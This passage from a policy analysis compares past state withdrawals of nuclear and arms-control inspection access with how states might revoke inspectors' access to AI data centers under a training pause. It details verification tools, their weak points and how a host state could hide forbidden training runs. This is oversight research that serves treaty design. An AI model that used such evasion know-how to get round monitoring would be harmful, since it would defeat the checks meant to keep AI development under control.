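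Russia's *Foreign Ministry statement on the Treaty on Measures for the Further Reduction* (2022) gives practical reasons for the exemptions: Western countries had closed their airspace to Russian aircraft after the invasion of Ukraine, transit countries had tightened their visa rules, and Covid was still spreading. The ministry promised to cancel the exemptions "immediately" once the two sides had solved these problems. Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov, however, said that the American notice had been the trigger and called it "an outright provocation", according to JURIST's *Russia halts nuclear arms inspections under New START treaty with US* (2022).

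The airspace closures were real, but Russia had not tried to send a team since February 2020, according to the US State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023), so it had never tested whether its inspectors could get through. Washington said the inspectors had valid visas and workable routes, including commercial flights. It also argued that the clause covered particular conditions at particular sites, and that Russia had named neither. This is the better reading, because if general travel trouble could exempt every site at once, inspection would be optional. But no outside body could rule on the dispute. The treaty left disputes to a Bilateral Consultative Commission, where the two governments met as equals, and Russia called off the commission's November 2022 session four days before it was due to start.

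On 21 February 2023 President Vladimir Putin went further and suspended Russia's participation in the treaty, which contains no provision for suspension. Russia also demanded more than it had the previous August, when it complained about flights and visas, problems that officials could have resolved. Now the Russian Foreign Ministry wanted "general de-escalation", and Ryabkov told reporters that the suspension would last at least until Washington abandoned its "hostile policy", above all over Ukraine, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023). As legal grounds, the ministry alleged that the United States had broken the treaty by removing over a hundred launchers and bombers from the count without letting Russia verify their conversion, and that circumstances had changed fundamentally since the signing. The United States called the suspension legally invalid.

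Analysts disagreed about why Russia suspended the treaty. *Russia Suspends the New START Treaty* (Polish Institute of International Affairs [PISM], 2023) describes the suspension as an attempt to force concessions over Ukraine by threatening an arms race. The analyst Heather Williams, quoted in *Understanding the Dispute Over New START* (Bugos, 2023), saw a similar motive but thought the attempt had probably failed. Andrey Baklitskiy, another arms control specialist quoted there, thought Russia had suspended the treaty simply "because relations are bad".

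Baklitskiy's view fits the record somewhat better. Russia never described a specific exchange that an American negotiator could have brought back to Washington, and "general de-escalation" is hard to deliver or even to recognize. Russia also had a security complaint like the one Iran would make after June 2025. It alleged that the United States had helped Ukraine attack bases covered by the treaty, and it considered Washington cynical for asking to inspect them. Putin may also have hoped for concessions.

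It is less likely that Russia was preparing to break the limit, because it said it would keep to the treaty's numbers and went on announcing missile launches. But nobody could check the warheads. In its last declaration, in September 2022, Russia reported 1,549 warheads, one below the limit, on 540 missiles and bombers. If it had then added one warhead to each of 50 missiles, the total would have risen to 1,599 without changing the number of missiles a satellite could count. The United States later judged that Russia might have gone slightly over the limit during parts of 2024, but could not be sure.

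The United States responded by withholding the same kinds of information and access that Russia had withheld. On 30 March 2023 it did not hand over its twice-yearly data on its forces. On 1 June it also stopped sending most notifications, revoked the visas of Russian inspectors and began withholding technical data from its missile tests. It continued to observe the treaty's limits, and it told Russia in advance that it would reverse each measure if Russia complied again. An international inspectorate such as the IAEA cannot retaliate in this way, because it has no nuclear plants of its own for Iran to inspect.

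The countermeasures did not work. American and Russian officials met in late May, and Russia "refused to change their current course", a State Department official said, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia to Consider U.S. Arms Control Proposal*. Reciprocity puts pressure on a state only if it values what it would lose, and Russia had not used its right to inspect for more than three years, so losing it cannot have hurt much. Russia can also learn much about American forces from congressional budgets and the press. In May the United States published its own warhead total, 1,419, in the interest of transparency, which gave Russia, with nothing in return, a small part of the information Washington was withholding.

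Inspections never resumed. In September 2025 Putin proposed that both countries observe the limits for a year after the treaty ended. President Trump first said this sounded "like a good idea" and later said that if the treaty expired, it expired, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI). When the treaty lapsed on 5 February 2026, the United States had not replied to the proposal (Liang, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*, 2026). In November 2026 China, Russia and the United States announced a dialogue on nuclear risks, but their joint statement included no steps toward new limits (Arms Control Association, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*, 2026).

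### What the cases have in common

| Case | What the state withdrew | Stated reason | Demand | Response | Did access return? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1998 | New inspections in August, all work with UNSCOM in October | No end to sanctions in sight; spying | End of the oil embargo; a new chairman | Condemnation, then four days of bombing | Briefly in November 1998; again in 2002 under threat of invasion |
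| North Korea, 2002–2003 | Seals, cameras, inspectors, NPT membership | The US had broken the 1994 deal | A non-aggression treaty | No treaty; later, talks | In 2007, for fuel oil |
| Iran, 2006 | Additional Protocol and extra surveillance | Referral to the Security Council | Return of its case to the Agency | Sanctions | In 2016, under the JCPOA |
| North Korea, 2008 | Seals and cameras, then access to Yongbyon | The US had delayed a promised step | Removal from the terrorism list | The US removed it | Within days |
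| North Korea, 2009 | All inspection | Security Council statement on its rocket launch | None that would restore access | More sanctions after the nuclear test | Not by 2025 |
| Russia, 2022–2023 | Inspections, then data and most notifications | Travel restrictions, then American hostility | Eased travel, then a change of policy on Ukraine | Matching, reversible countermeasures | No; the treaty expired in 2026 |

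In most of these cases, the state was getting little from inspections by the time it ended them. Oil deliveries to North Korea had stopped, the embargo on Iraq had no end date, and Russia wasn't using its own inspection rights. This fits the condition pG > qS + B, because B was small. But it is weak confirmation, because governments in a bitter dispute can nearly always point to some benefit they have lost.

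The size of the demand seems to matter more than how much access the state withdraws. North Korea got off the terrorism list in a few weeks by asking for something small that Washington had already promised. Iraq wanted an embargo lifted and Russia wanted a different policy on a war, and neither got what it wanted. Iran's 2021 demand for the full removal of sanctions was similarly large. Threats of force twice made Iraq let inspectors back in, but each time an attack followed within months, so other governments had little reason to think complying would keep them safe.

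Several features of Iran's conduct after 2018 are common. Iraq and Russia also moved in stages, and North Korea also directed its demands at Washington rather than at the inspectors. Iran itself had used a law to constrain its government in 2005, and did so again in 2020. Its 2021 offer of sealed recordings was unusual, because the other governments could offer only future access. Iran also had a stronger grievance than most, because the United States had left the deal while the Agency was still reporting that Iran was complying.

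These cases cannot show how often inspected states shut inspectors out, or how often doing so works, because the list includes only countries that withdrew access. There are four of them, and North Korea accounts for half of the six episodes. More than 180 states have comprehensive safeguards agreements with the Agency, and very few have ever expelled its inspectors. South Africa joined the NPT in 1991, disclosed two years later that it had built and dismantled six nuclear bombs, and invited inspectors to go anywhere they liked. The list also leaves out any state that got what it wanted just by hinting that it might withdraw access, so the threat could work more often than these cases suggest.

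## What access to data centers would be traded for resumed training?

Iran withheld inspection access that it had granted years earlier, whereas states would first have to negotiate access to AI data centers. If they traded access for resumed training, the pause would cover training runs above a set number of arithmetic operations (FLOP), and a state could resume once inspectors were able to verify what its large computing clusters were doing. That state would regain full use of its expensive machines, and its rivals would learn whether it was training more than the agreement allowed.

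During the pause, companies would presumably keep serving their existing models to users, which takes the same kinds of chips as training. So inspectors could not verify the pause just by checking that a data center was switched off.

Published proposals already contain the main elements of this exchange. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight of them and described a regime that they consider technically sufficient. All AI chips go into monitored facilities, inspectors at first have continuous physical access, and operators shut down any chips whose work nobody can verify. They argue that reliable verification of that work would let permitted computing continue, which would make governments more willing to join.

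No international agreement gives inspectors access to AI data centers. According to Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), international proposals "remain at the conceptual or early negotiation stage", and even domestic rules in the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have relied on computing figures that developers report themselves. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to build the missing technical and governance tools. One of the two nearest official steps is a US-Chinese channel for handling AI incidents, reported in September by ABC News in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The other is UN Secretary-General António Guterres's call in November for a framework with independent oversight within a year, covered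 in Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). An incident channel does not give inspectors the right to enter data centers, and Guterres left the form of the oversight open.

### What inspectors would have to establish

Inspectors would start by finding out how many chips there are and where they are. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates by Epoch AI, a research group, that there are 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the world. Epoch could trace 15.7 million to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming an owner, and the remaining 3.36 million belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Even when the owner of a chip is known, its location may not be. Epoch's catalog of large data centers, which wasn't meant to include small sites, covers only about 15% of the chips. A state could give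 inspectors access to every data center it had declared and still train a model in an undeclared one.

At each declared site, inspectors would then need to know whether the chips were training a model or serving users. Training repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior, and the chips have to exchange these adjustments constantly. Serving does not change the parameters and mostly sends out text. The distinction is not always this clear. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) concentrates on pre-training, the initial and usually largest stage, but warns that agreements may eventually have to cover later training and the serving of models too.

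Finally, inspectors would have to put a limit on the size of each run. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", which resembles the uranium accounting in Iran's safeguards agreement:

largest possible hidden run = (chip-hours available − chip-hours verified) × most operations a chip can do in an hour

Suppose a data center has 20,000 chips. Over 30 days they provide 14.4 million chip-hours, of which inspectors verify 13.9 million. If each chip can do at most 10^15 operations a second, the other 500,000 chip-hours could provide up to 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP of hidden training. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP. If that threshold were the limit, one month's unverified computing would be too little to conceal a forbidden run. But a developer can save a partly trained model and continue later, so if the same share went unverified every month, the hidden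 total could pass the threshold in the sixth month.

### Counting chips and watching the building

Counting chips needs no new technology. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could begin immediately if governments let them in, and Ansari rates on-site inspection as deployable now. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest giving each chip a unique identifier, which inspectors would compare with the declared inventory. They also cite the IAEA's numbered seals as a precedent. But technicians have to open racks of chips to replace failed parts, so inspectors would have to return often to reseal them.

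Cameras can show whether someone carries chips out or changes the cabling. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, five include cameras and seven include on-site inspectors. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes remote video inspections and live walkthroughs as relatively established but fairly invasive. In a live walkthrough, an auditor directs the person holding the camera. These methods are meant to catch smuggled chips, but the paper suggests that they could later be used for international agreements.

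Seals and cameras cannot show what a chip is computing. At Natanz, inspectors could sample the uranium to see what the centrifuges had done, but a chip looks the same after a forbidden training run as it does after a month of answering users' questions.

### Measuring power and network traffic

A large training run draws a lot of power for a long time. Operators already meter electricity, and inspectors could convert the readings into a rough estimate of the operations performed. According to Ansari, power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, and nobody has published the rate of false alarms. Software that combines power readings with network traffic and chip activity has identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, but the operators in those tests were not trying to deceive anyone. Scher and Thiergart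 expect it to be difficult to classify work from power use when a government is trying to disguise that work.

Network traffic may be more informative, because chips exchange so much data during training. If each adjustment takes two bytes, one full set of adjustments to a model with 100 billion parameters is 200 gigabytes, whereas a thousand-word answer is about six kilobytes. Scher and Thiergart would use this difference to prevent training as well as detect it. Inspectors would divide the chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The slow connections could easily carry text, but not the adjustments for a large training run. Scher and Thiergart think this would require only minor changes to existing technology, along with physical access to check the cables.

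The main threat to this method is that developers are learning to train with less communication. Ansari reports that startups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on computers on different continents, linked by ordinary internet connections. Those models are small by current standards, but an agreement would need a way to tighten its limits as the techniques improved.

Inspectors could also record the traffic instead of restricting it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes doing this at the link that carries all traffic between a data center and the outside world. Inspectors could later use the recording as evidence when checking what the data center had computed. It would not help them find computers that the host state had never declared.

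### Verification hardware beside the chips

A more ambitious tool is a secure device that sits next to the AI chips and monitors them. It might take snapshots of a chip's memory and compare them with the work the operator has declared. Its enclosure could destroy the chip if someone tampered with it.

Estimates of how soon such devices could be ready vary widely. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, suggests that separate devices might take as little as several months of focused effort. But the report adds that nobody yet knows how difficult or expensive it would be to install its network-based version at scale. Building new monitoring functions into AI chips would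 take much longer. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, and four more years before enough of the new chips were in use.

Separate devices would also be easier for rival governments to trust, because the governments could build them together in older, simpler chip factories or test the devices without damaging them. Harack and colleagues note that nobody can check the whole structure of a leading AI chip without destroying it, so a government might reasonably suspect that a monitoring function inside the chip had a second, secret purpose.

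By the summer of 2026 this work had reached the pilot stage. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware firm Amodo, describes the firm's pilot of network taps and re-computation on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The startup Lucid Computing runs a testbed of servers with H100 chips, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the verification methods and publishes the results, including failures. This is useful progress, but a single rack holds at most a few dozen of these chips, and a frontier data center has tens of thousands or more.

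### Re-computing a sample of the work

Inspectors can check a log by repeating some of the work in it. In the scheme that Harack and colleagues describe, the data center first produces a cryptographic commitment, a short string computed from its records. The string doesn't reveal the records, but it would no longer match them if the operator later altered them. The operator then supplies the real code and data to a neutral data center that both sides built and secured together. Computers there check whether the records match the commitment and whether the work followed the rules, and inspectors see only the result.

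Inspectors would repeat only a sample of the logged work, because repeating all of it would take as much computing as the original. If 1% of the segments in a log are false and inspectors repeat 300 at random, the chance that they find at least one false segment is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. If they repeat 100, the chance is about 63%.

This calculation assumes that a false segment always fails the test. But an operator might devise code and data that give the right answer when inspectors rerun them while concealing what the chips were really for. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists detecting such forgeries as an unsolved problem. Sampling also misses work that the operator left out of the log, so inspectors would still need the count of chip-hours. The neutral data center also does not exist, and Scher and Thiergart call such shared infrastructure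 "a tall order".

### Interviewing staff

Interviews and whistleblower programs could start soonest, because they need little technology. A forbidden training run would need engineers, and inspectors could question them separately and compare their answers. Baker and colleagues think the results would depend on how many people were involved, how loyal they were and how well they could lie. A government can also frighten its own citizens, and Wasil and colleagues point out that it might physically or digitally block employees from contacting inspectors. They suggest regular in-person meetings as a partial remedy, but these would need the host state's permission.

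### Which tools depend on the host state's consent?

Wasil and colleagues sort ten verification methods by whose cooperation they require:

- Five are national technical means, which other governments can use without the host state's approval: remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence.
- Three are access-dependent: inspections of data centers, of chip factories and of AI developers.
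- Two are hardware-dependent: chips that report their location and chips that report forbidden uses. These need an agreement that includes the main chip manufacturers.

National technical means can find large sites but reveal little about the work done there. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably detect data centers above about 10 megawatts, enough power for roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. Wasil and colleagues note that a government could also hide a data center by putting it underground or releasing its heat into a large body of water. Intelligence agencies might steal more detailed information, but Harack and colleagues doubt they could do so reliably for all of a rival's computing.

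Hardware-dependent methods still rely partly on the host state. A chip can report its location by answering a signal from a server at a known place, since the response time limits how far away the chip can be. But the chip is in the host's building and uses the host's network, so the host can disconnect it. Losing contact would warn inspectors, but they would not know what the chip did next. The host could keep using the disconnected chip unless it was designed to stop working without renewed permission.

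Wasil and colleagues did not classify every tool described above. Network taps, separate verification devices and re-computation belong with the access-dependent methods, because each requires either installing equipment in the host's buildings or getting records from the host.

| Tool | Readiness | Depends on | What survives if the host sends inspectors away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite and infrared images | In use; reliable only for large sites | Outside observation | All of it, but it shows buildings and heat, not the work |
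| Customs and financial records, whistleblowers | In use in other fields | Outside observation | Most of it, though sources inside the country may be harder to reach |
| Chip counts and seals | Ready | Access | The last count, which becomes less accurate as chips arrive or move |
| Cameras | Ready | Access | Footage already sent abroad |
| Power meters on site | Ready for rough estimates | Access | Past readings, and cruder estimates from outside |
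| Network taps and verification devices | In pilots | Access | Data already sent abroad |
| Sampled re-computation | In pilots | Access | Results of past checks |
| Staff interviews | Ready | Access | Past testimony, and people who leave the country |
| Chips that report location or use | Location reports soon; reports of use need research | Chip design | Reports, for as long as the host lets the chips send them |

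The host state can shut off nearly all the tools that could verify whether a known data center is training a forbidden model. Outside observation would still give other governments a fairly good idea of how much computing power the host had at its large sites.

### How the main proposals differ

Scher and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US nonprofit, are the most willing to rely on physical access. They concede that the great majority of the methods they reviewed need years of research. But they argue that inspectors with enough access can often do without the missing technology, so many agreements could probably be verified even if governments needed them very soon.

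Harack and colleagues appear to disagree, concluding that rules on data center computing cannot be verified today but could be after about five years of serious effort. The difference comes mainly from what they expect host states to tolerate. They assume that militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, which a treaty might also have to cover. Inspectors would then need methods that confirm compliance without revealing anything else, and those methods are the least developed. If both sources are right, states could trade access for resumed training soon only by letting inspectors see a great deal, which would give a host state more access to withhold in a later dispute.

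Baker and colleagues, most of them at the research institute RAND, propose six largely independent layers of verification to provide redundancy: security features in the chips, network taps, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programs, interviews and national intelligence. They believe that each layer, fully developed, could verify compliance on its own, and that the layers involving people could provide some assurance with relatively little preparation. Harack and colleagues have less confidence in testimony and would not let an agreement rest on it alone. Their caution seems safer if a government is determined to cheat, since it can choose who works on a secret project and punish anyone who talks. Even under the six-layer plan, a host state that expelled inspectors would disable most of the layers together, because only national intelligence is designed to work without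 the state's help.

In June 2026, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari published *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, which analyzes 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control agreements from 1959 to 2015, using a database at Uppsala University. They found that inspectors from international institutions use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as inspectors whom states send to each other. They recommend creating an AI inspectorate. It would rely mainly on continuous monitoring, including data from power grids, chip exports and cloud services, and would visit sites when something looked wrong. Unusual computing activity would trigger some visits automatically, because states are often reluctant to accuse a country with a powerful ally.

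The comparison measures how often treaties use a method, not how well it works. Remote monitoring is also not necessarily harder to withdraw, since Iran cut off the Agency's access to data from its online enrichment monitors in a day. Some of the information in the Uppsala plan, such as chip export records, would come from other countries, but the host state would control much of the rest, and the plan describes some of it as voluntary. It is also uncertain which precedent applies. In the database, states inspect each other under 95% of bilateral treaties, so the precedent for a deal between only the United States and China would be mutual inspection, as in New START, rather than inspection by an international agency.

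### What would host states fear?

An AI inspector with too much access might be able to leave with a copy of the model, whereas a nuclear inspector cannot leave with the uranium being weighed. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a drive the size of a matchbox. Training methods and customers' data are also valuable and just as easy to copy. A network tap that can read the traffic between chips could in principle copy all of these, so host states have good reason to worry about the tools that would give inspectors the most information.

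Wasil and colleagues suggest limiting access so that inspectors can confirm no forbidden training is taking place but cannot see exactly what the chips are doing. The neutral data center has the same purpose. Baker and colleagues would have both sides examine every tap and sensor closely before installation. Recruitment could add to the problem, because inspectors who understood what they were looking at would be attractive to the host's competitors. The Uppsala comparison estimates that international inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

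Military secrets are harder to protect, because a government may not want to admit that a data center does military work. Harack and colleagues advise states to keep AI facilities away from sensitive military equipment, so that inspecting the facilities later does not expose the equipment. They also suggest research into data centers built in containers, which inspectors could verify and monitor and a military could then move to undisclosed locations. Keeping the locations secret would conflict with the inspectors' need to know where the chips are, unless monitoring equipment could travel with the container and report on its work without revealing its position.

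Governments may also fear that inspection would help an enemy choose targets, as Iran has argued since 2025. Inspectors would add little for the biggest data centers, because satellite images and public records already show where they are. But a complete declaration would also reveal smaller sites that rivals might never have found, and the host state could not take that information back by expelling the inspectors.

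## Could data center access be revoked in the same way?

A host state could shut inspectors out of its data centers in the same stages that Iran used, because the cameras, network taps and power meters would all be in buildings it controls. The damage would probably come sooner, because in about a month a large cluster could train a model on the scale of most that the AI company Anthropic released in 2026. It is much less certain that the host would win a concession this way, because a rival that had paused its own training could respond by resuming it.

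### A withdrawal in three steps

Suppose a state joins a pause on AI training and later opens its largest data center to inspectors in return for permission to resume training below an agreed limit. The site holds 100,000 chips, each roughly as powerful as an Nvidia H100. Inspectors visit without warning, and their cameras and network recorders send data abroad. Then the state quarrels with the United States over chip export controls, which it wants lifted.

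The host first ends unannounced visits but still allows scheduled ones. Inspectors can still count the chips and read the recordings. But they can no longer arrive unexpectedly while technicians are changing the cabling, and the host has time to empty an undeclared room before they come. Other governments would struggle to justify a strong response because nearly all the monitoring continues.

Some months later, the state stops sending the recordings abroad. The devices keep running, but the recordings stay on site under the inspectors' seals, and the state promises to release them once the export controls are lifted. (Iran took these first two steps on the same day.) Like Iran's, the sealed recordings would discourage cheating only if the state expected to release them. It might instead decide that a finished model was worth more than the recordings, and delete them.

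Finally, the state has the monitoring equipment removed and leaves the cluster running. Inspectors would then have less to check than they did in Iran, where they could still measure the uranium at enrichment plants under the 1974 agreement after June 2022. A data center has no later stage of production to inspect, because the chips that inspectors can no longer monitor produce the finished model. Other governments could use the last chip count and outside images of the site to estimate the most the cluster might have computed, but not what it had actually done.

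### How much training fits into a gap?

That maximum is easy to calculate:

computing done in a gap = chips × most operations per chip per second × share of that speed achieved × seconds

If each chip can do 10^15 operations a second and the training software achieves 40% of that, a cluster of 100,000 chips can do 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second. In three weeks it could do about 7 × 10^25 FLOP, in four months 4 × 10^26, and in twelve months 1.3 × 10^27. Iran took almost sixteen months to go from withholding recordings to removing cameras. In that time the cluster could do 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP.

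These totals mean little without a limit to compare them with, and proposed limits vary widely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval for those above 10^22. Anthropic has recommended since June 2026 that regulation of large developers' models begin at 10^25 FLOP, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

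The best public figure for the size of recent frontier models also comes from Anthropic. On 4 December 2026 the company disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that set performance records, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The figure includes the later stages of training, as backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Anthropic's largest models may have taken more. Vladimir Nesov, an outsider replying to that post, guesses 3 × 10^26 FLOP for Claude Fable 5.0 and 1.5 × 10^27 for a successor planned for 2027.

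| Training run | Size in FLOP | Time on the 100,000-chip cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Approval threshold in Scher and colleagues' draft | 10^22 | 4 minutes |
| Ban threshold in the same draft | 10^24 | 7 hours |
| DeepSeek-R1, by Scher and colleagues' figure | 4 × 10^24 | 28 hours |
| Anthropic's recommended regulatory threshold | 10^25 | 3 days |
| Upper bound for most 2026 Claude models | 10^26 | 29 days |
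| Nesov's figure for Claude Fable 5.0 | 3 × 10^26 | 87 days |
| Nesov's guess for a 2027 model | 1.5 × 10^27 | 14 months |

The calculation assumes several things in the host's favor: the whole cluster works on a single run, there are no long breakdowns, and the code, data and staff are ready on the first day. A real developer also uses a lot of computing power on experiments that never become a product. If the cluster had been serving users, they would lose service, and some would notice.

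Other assumptions make the times in the table too long. A developer can save a partly trained model during a permitted run and finish it in the gap, so the gap has to cover only the remaining training. The host could also link other data centers to the first or train with less precise numbers. Nesov notes that chips of this generation usually run about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, which would halve all the times.

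More efficient algorithms also shorten the gap needed to train a model. Nesov estimates that methods that became available in 2026 do about three times as much capability-building work with the same computing. If that is right, a model that would have taken 3 × 10^26 FLOP now takes 10^26, and the cluster can train it in 29 days instead of 87. A three-week gap would then allow as much work as a nine-week gap did under the older methods. If an agreement fixed its limit in FLOP and never revised it, the host could do more each year with a gap of the same length.

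Later stages of training further weaken the link between FLOP and danger. In reinforcement learning, developers have a model attempt tasks and reward it for success. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that this stage does not change pretraining loss, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Radar Digital cites Kaplan's data showing that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. A host state that had already trained a permitted model could therefore use a gap in inspections to improve it considerably without starting a new model.

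BackslashN thinks Anthropic's disclosure is "really bad news" for agreements that depend on verifying computing. The main example is Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a verified deal between the United States and China. Plan A would make research on algorithms public, reasoning that every cluster large enough to exploit it would be under inspection. If frontier training needs less computing than Plan A's designers thought, smaller clusters matter more. Nesov replies that the effect depends on how much computing the dangerous capabilities need. If they appear only in models above 10^26 FLOP, the disclosure changes little. Nobody knows the actual threshold, so a cautious negotiator would have to assume it could be lower.

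### Why a computing gap is harder to repair

The hypothetical cluster needs 29 days to perform 10^26 FLOP, which happens to be close to the three to four weeks that Grossi gave Iran in June 2022 to let the cameras back. Grossi's limit concerned the IAEA's ability to reconstruct what the workshops had made, whereas 29 days would be long enough for the host to finish what the agreement was meant to prevent.

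A short gap in monitoring is therefore more serious in a data center than in a centrifuge workshop. After three weeks without cameras, Iran might have had some extra rotors, but it would still have had to build them into centrifuges, install the centrifuges and enrich uranium, either in plants that inspectors were visiting or in a secret plant that it had managed to build and supply. In the same time, the hypothetical host could have trained a model with seven times the compute allowed by a 10^25 limit and had it ready to use.

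Seven hours would be enough to reach a limit of 10^24 FLOP. A power failure or a broken network link can last that long, so inspectors would have to decide whether each fault was an accident or a violation. A host could also stage a few faults to test how much inspectors would tolerate. This is partly why Scher and colleagues also want to ban groups of more than sixteen H100-class chips outside monitored sites. On the same assumptions, sixteen chips would need almost five years to reach 10^24 FLOP.

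If inspectors return, they can recount the chips, and the count will be as reliable as it was before the gap if the host presents all of them. But inspectors cannot see what the chips did during the gap. Uranium leaves traces, such as the particles the Agency found at Iran's undeclared sites, whereas a chip used for a month on a forbidden run carries no such residue. The operator's logs might show what happened, but the host would have had sole control of them throughout.

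Inspectors also cannot confirm that a state has reversed a forbidden training run. A state that has enriched too much uranium can dilute it or ship it abroad while inspectors watch, and the Agency can confirm the amount. But deleting a forbidden model in front of inspectors does not rule out a hidden copy on another drive, and even a state that had deleted every copy would struggle to prove it.

The host's gains are limited because a model is valuable only if somebody uses it. If the host released the model or used it widely, rivals would probably notice what it could do. But a government could use the model quietly, for example for weapons research or for building better AI, and other governments might then have little evidence of what it could do.

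Sealed recordings from a data center would lose their value as a bargaining chip faster than Iran's did. Iran's recordings would have been useful to the Agency even after a year, because rotors that had left a workshop in 2021 presumably still existed and inspectors could have looked for them. A recording that revealed a forbidden training run a year late would mostly confirm that a rival already had the model. The other side would want the recordings most in the first weeks, so the host would have strong leverage early on but little time to use it. Negotiations as slow as those over the JCPOA, which lasted from April 2021 to September 2022, would outlast most of the recordings' value.

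### Would the host have more to gain than Iran?

Iran was the weaker party. It depended on oil sales that the United States could obstruct, and it had no comparable way to hurt the American economy. The United States and China have the most AI chips, and neither is easy to punish. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) concludes that if no signatory could halt another's chips, great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations. Russia's suspension of New START suggests that reputation may matter little during a wider conflict.

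The host would also lose less by withdrawing access. Iran's reward for accepting inspection was relief from sanctions, which other governments provided and could take away. In an access-for-training exchange, the host's reward is training, which it does on its own chips and can continue after the inspectors leave. In the condition pG > qS + B, B would be close to zero unless the agreement made permission to train depend on continued access and somebody could enforce that requirement.

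If the agreement is mutual, however, one valuable benefit does depend on access, since the rival also holds back as long as it accepts that the host is complying. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) describes this trade-off with a simple game between two countries that have paused. In the baseline example, before the cost of monitoring, each country receives 2.5 if both keep the pause and 1.0 if both race. If one advances and the other waits, the one that advances receives 3.2 and the other receives 0.6. Gan stresses that the values are illustrative.

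If a host in Gan's game shuts inspectors out and resumes forbidden training, it gains 0.7 if the rival does nothing and loses 1.5 if the rival restarts its own training in time. The host therefore loses on average once the chance of a timely restart exceeds about 32%. The rival has good reason to restart, since racing is worth 1.0 to it and waiting only 0.6. Iran faced no comparable danger in 2021, because the United States was not holding back a program of its own in return for the cameras. Withdrawal is therefore a worse way to extract a concession from an equal, provided the equal can tell early enough that it needs to respond.

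A host that wanted a concession might only seal the recordings and promise that it was still keeping to the limit. The rival would then have to choose between granting the concession to get the recordings and ending a pause that the host might still be observing. The host has the most leverage in this situation, which resembles the one Iran created with its sealed recordings.

The host might also want nothing that a negotiator could offer. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that shared fear of AI does not settle who keeps the technological lead or how states divide the gains. In Friedman's view, Plan A gives China time to catch up, which the United States would be unlikely to accept, while China would see a deal that preserved a decisive American advantage as containment. Under either deal, one government might decide a few years later that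 the balance had moved against it. It could then end inspections to improve its strategic position, as Iraq and Russia arguably did, and a modest concession would not get the recordings released.

Companies own most large AI data centers, whereas the Iranian state ran the sites that the Agency inspected. A government could order a company to lock inspectors out, or it could let the company refuse them entry and then say that its courts needed time to decide. Iran's shifting explanations for keeping inspectors out of the Karaj workshop made its motives hard to read, and a dispute between a government and a company could be just as hard to read, whether or not it was genuine. Some companies operate data centers abroad, so two governments might each blame the other. However, companies have investors, foreign customers and employees who change jobs, and hiding a training run from all of them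 is harder than hiding it from the staff of a state enterprise.

A host could easily find a respectable reason to revoke access. Iran blamed the Agency's cameras for helping saboteurs, and Iraq accused UN inspectors of spying. A similar charge would be plausible and very hard to disprove for AI, because an inspector at an AI data center might really be able to copy a valuable model. A physical or cyber attack on a data center would provide another reason, as the bombing of June 2025 did for Iran. Even if the host were sincere, other governments would have the same gap in their knowledge.

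### How fast could an AI breakout be?

The policy researcher Miles Brundage (2025) made the comparison with Iran in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, while the bombing was still under way. He favors creating such a body, which would need access to data centers and a reputation for neutrality. The IAEA largely had comparable access in Iran and a reputation for neutrality, and hardly anyone disputed its main findings, but Iran was bombed anyway. Inspectors can establish facts, but governments may still disagree about how to respond, or one may have already decided to act.

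Brundage adds that some facts are much harder to establish than others. The United States and Israel disagreed in 2025 about whether Iran had decided to build a weapon, although both knew roughly how much uranium it had. Inspectors could probably keep track of the ten largest AI data centers, but tracking the largest thousand would be much harder. Inspectors might also be unable to tell whether a company had switched off a safety feature that was slowing its research.

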